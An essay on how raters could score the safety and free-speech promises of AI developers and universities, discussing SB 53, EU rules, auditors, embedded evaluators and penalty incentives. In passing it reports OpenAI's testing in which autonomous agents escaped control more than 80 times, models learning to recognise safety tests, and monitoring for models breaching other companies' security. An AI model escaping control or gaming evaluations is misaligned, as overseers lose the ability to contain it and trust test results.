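The University of Texas at Austin ranked 124th in FIRE's 2027 ranking. With 250 respondents and the spread of answers assumed earlier, sampling error alone could move its score by about 1.5 points in either direction. If every other school's score stayed fixed, that margin would cover ranks from about 100th to 160th. Applicants would learn more about what the survey can establish from that range than from the single rank.

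Ranges make for duller headlines, and when two overlap, readers may assume the institutions are equal even though one is probably somewhat better. Ranges also cover only the kinds of error the rater has estimated. A range based on sampling error, for example, doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether an endorsement should count for 3 points or none.

### What makes a declaration checkable

A declaration is checkable if people outside the institution could later agree on whether it was kept. It has to state what triggers the promise, what the institution will then do, and by when, and someone outside the institution has to be able to see the evidence.

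Stelling and colleagues look in safety frameworks for two paired thresholds, a measurable sign of risk and a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once that sign appears. For example, a hypothetical company might promise that if a trial finds that a model doubles the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried for 500 hours to get the same help past its safeguards and failed. A company that says it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate" can decide later what would trigger the pause, whether to pause at all, and what standard its safeguards must meet.

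For a commitment to be checkable, the company also has to name who has the authority to carry it out. Otherwise, a promise that "the company" will stop is hard to rely on. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, and it advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

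The same approach works for universities. Raters can check whether a university keeps a promise never to withdraw an invitation because of a speaker's views, and to publish the reasons within ten days of any cancellation on safety grounds, but they cannot check a statement like "We value open debate."

A rater can test a promise's wording by asking two people to judge it against the same record and checking whether they agree. If careful readers disagree, as researchers sometimes did when scoring the White House commitments, the promise deserves few points.

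Scoring for specific wording can reward trivial promises, which are often the easiest to check. A company could promise to post its framework online every 1 March and do so every year. The rater therefore also has to judge how important each promise is, and people will disagree about that.

Even a well-worded promise is of little use to a rater if the institution can quietly replace it. A scorecard could display every earlier version, with the date of each change and the reason given. California's SB 53 makes this easier because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An archive takes work to maintain. It can also embarrass an institution that has honestly corrected a mistake, so the reason should appear next to the change.

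### Laws that hold AI developers to their own words

A declaration also deserves more weight when breaking it has consequences. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most direct attempt to impose consequences on companies that break their safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an effort to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

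Developers must publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards, assesses risk thresholds and applies safeguards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

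The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, though several violations could add up. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so a customer or rival who notices a broken promise has to persuade the state to act.

Someone also has to notice when a company breaks its commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable, arguing that companies should design their own practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies check their claims. But it also calls on California to strengthen its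 capacity to evaluate models, because otherwise the state would rely more on trust than on verification.

California has other ways to act on a safety promise. When it sued OpenAI in November 2026, it brought claims for unfair competition and public nuisance and sought $2,500 for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the attorney general called the company's public promises about safety and security deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a company will still be bound by a promise it moves from a framework to a blog post.

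The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports of very different events, not 80 confirmed attacks. An official inquiry obtained this count, which no scorecard had and which a rater relying on published material could not have obtained.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it accepts set criteria for the framework it submits to the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is far more than California's maximum for a single violation. However, a public rater may see less than the regulator does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these regimes, notes that developers often redact the safety protocols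 they publish.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An audit could supply the verification that SB 53 lacks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 will add independent audits from 2028. A rater could then give more credit to a framework that an auditor has compared with the company's practice than to one that only the company has assessed.

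California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them, although hiring one can reduce a developer's legal liability. In September 2026, the state created a register of AI auditors and a voluntary scheme for state-approved verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that could impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The law as signed makes registration compulsory in 2029, but the governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

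Auditors can more easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised than whether those tests reveal the danger. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard for evaluators to learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Within weeks, the two pledges would have scored differently on verification.

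Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice drew attention because Anthropic pays for it and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

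A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

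Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. A scorecard that recorded only whether a company hosts outside evaluators would treat the two arrangements the same. A better one would record who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator can see and who can block publication. Anthropic is the main source for these terms, so full credit should wait until METR has published something the company would have preferred to keep private, or has confirmed that it could.

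OpenAI said in October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On that evidence, a rater in October would have recorded OpenAI's pledge as untested rather than broken and deducted no points, because the contracts were still under negotiation and OpenAI had not refused to sign them.

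### When a university's promise binds it

Endorsing the Chicago Statement adds little enforceable protection at a public university, because the First Amendment already binds the university and students and professors can sue with or without the endorsement. A rater might reasonably give the endorsement fewer points there than at a private university that had made the Statement binding.

The First Amendment does not generally restrict private universities, so their own promises matter more. Courts in many states treat a private university's relationship with its students or staff as partly contractual, and look for the terms in handbooks and similar documents. They are more willing to enforce a specific promise, such as a right to a hearing, than a general statement of values.

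Marquette University, a private Catholic university in Wisconsin, suspended Professor John McAdams after he criticised a graduate instructor by name on his blog. His contract included a guarantee that the university would not use dismissal to restrain his academic freedom. In 2018 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that Marquette had broken the contract. McAdams won because the promise was in his contract, and he would have had a much weaker case if the university had only endorsed academic freedom on its website.

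A rater can easily check whether a private university has written its free speech principles into its handbook or contracts, and whether the same document disclaims any intention to be bound by them. The contractual commitment to First Amendment rules that Schanzenbach and Yuracko propose would earn full marks. State law can also substitute for a promise. California's Leonard Law bars most private colleges, other than religious ones, from disciplining students for speech that the First Amendment would protect off campus.

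### Will institutions promise less?

Penalties for broken promises may teach institutions to make fewer of them, or vaguer ones. Suppose that a kept promise earns *a* points, a broken one loses *b*, and an institution thinks it has a probability *q* of keeping the promise if events test it. Promising then pays only if

q > b / (a + b)

If a scorecard awards 10 points for a kept promise and deducts 10 for a broken one, an institution can expect to gain from making a promise only if it is more than 50% confident of keeping it. If the deduction rises to 30 points, it needs to be more than 75% confident. A heavier penalty makes each remaining promise more informative, in line with Spence's theory of signalling, but it also discourages institutions from making ambitious promises they might well have kept.

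Employment law offers a precedent. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that promises about dismissal in a company manual could bind the employer. The court added that an employer could avoid this by stating prominently that it was promising nothing in the manual. Such disclaimers are now routine in American staff handbooks.

The evidence from AI is less clear. Several developers have weakened their pledges to pause, but they cite competition, not fear of penalties. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, though they may have anticipated it. FLI reports that five leading developers published new or fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. Since companies were writing more,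 the likelier danger is that they will write at length without making firm commitments. No study appears to have isolated the effect of penalties on what institutions promise.

A rater can make vagueness unprofitable by treating a promise that nobody could check as if it did not exist. Silence needs a different remedy, a minimum commitment that every institution must make or lose points. If the absence of a required promise costs *m* points, the condition becomes

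q > (b − m) / (a + b)

Suppose a scorecard adds 10 points for a kept promise, subtracts 30 for a broken one, and subtracts 20 if the institution makes no promise. An institution then needs to be only slightly more than 25% confident of keeping a promise to expect a higher score from making it than from making none.

Suppose the rater in the earlier example requires five core promises and deducts 10 points for each one missing or broken. Ash would score −20 if it promised nothing, so it would no longer gain by staying silent. But Birch, which has made only two of the five promises, drops from 100 to 70 and falls behind Cedar. Birch can regain those 30 points by writing down three things it already does, while Ash would have to change its behaviour to gain as much.

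Ash can still cut promises above the minimum. If it has kept two of the five core promises and broken two, with one untested, deleting its four other promises would raise its score from 20 to 30. Readers could detect the deletion only from a record of past versions.

Legislators can impose a minimum more effectively than raters can. SB 53 already prevents large developers from escaping scrutiny by publishing nothing, but it lets them decide much of what they publish. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In August, OpenAI had asked for a narrower minimum that would require developers under SB 53 to monitor models in training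 or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Minimum standards can also go wrong. *Trust but Verify* warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, because AI changes so quickly. If companies must promise to run a particular test, they could still be running it long after models have learned to recognise it.

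Institutions also need a way to correct mistaken promises. A rater could accept a revision without penalty if the institution explained it and applied it only to future cases, so that it couldn't rewrite a promise just as the promise was about to become difficult to keep. For example, an AI developer's old framework would still apply to any model already in training, and a university's old speech policy would still apply to any event already booked.
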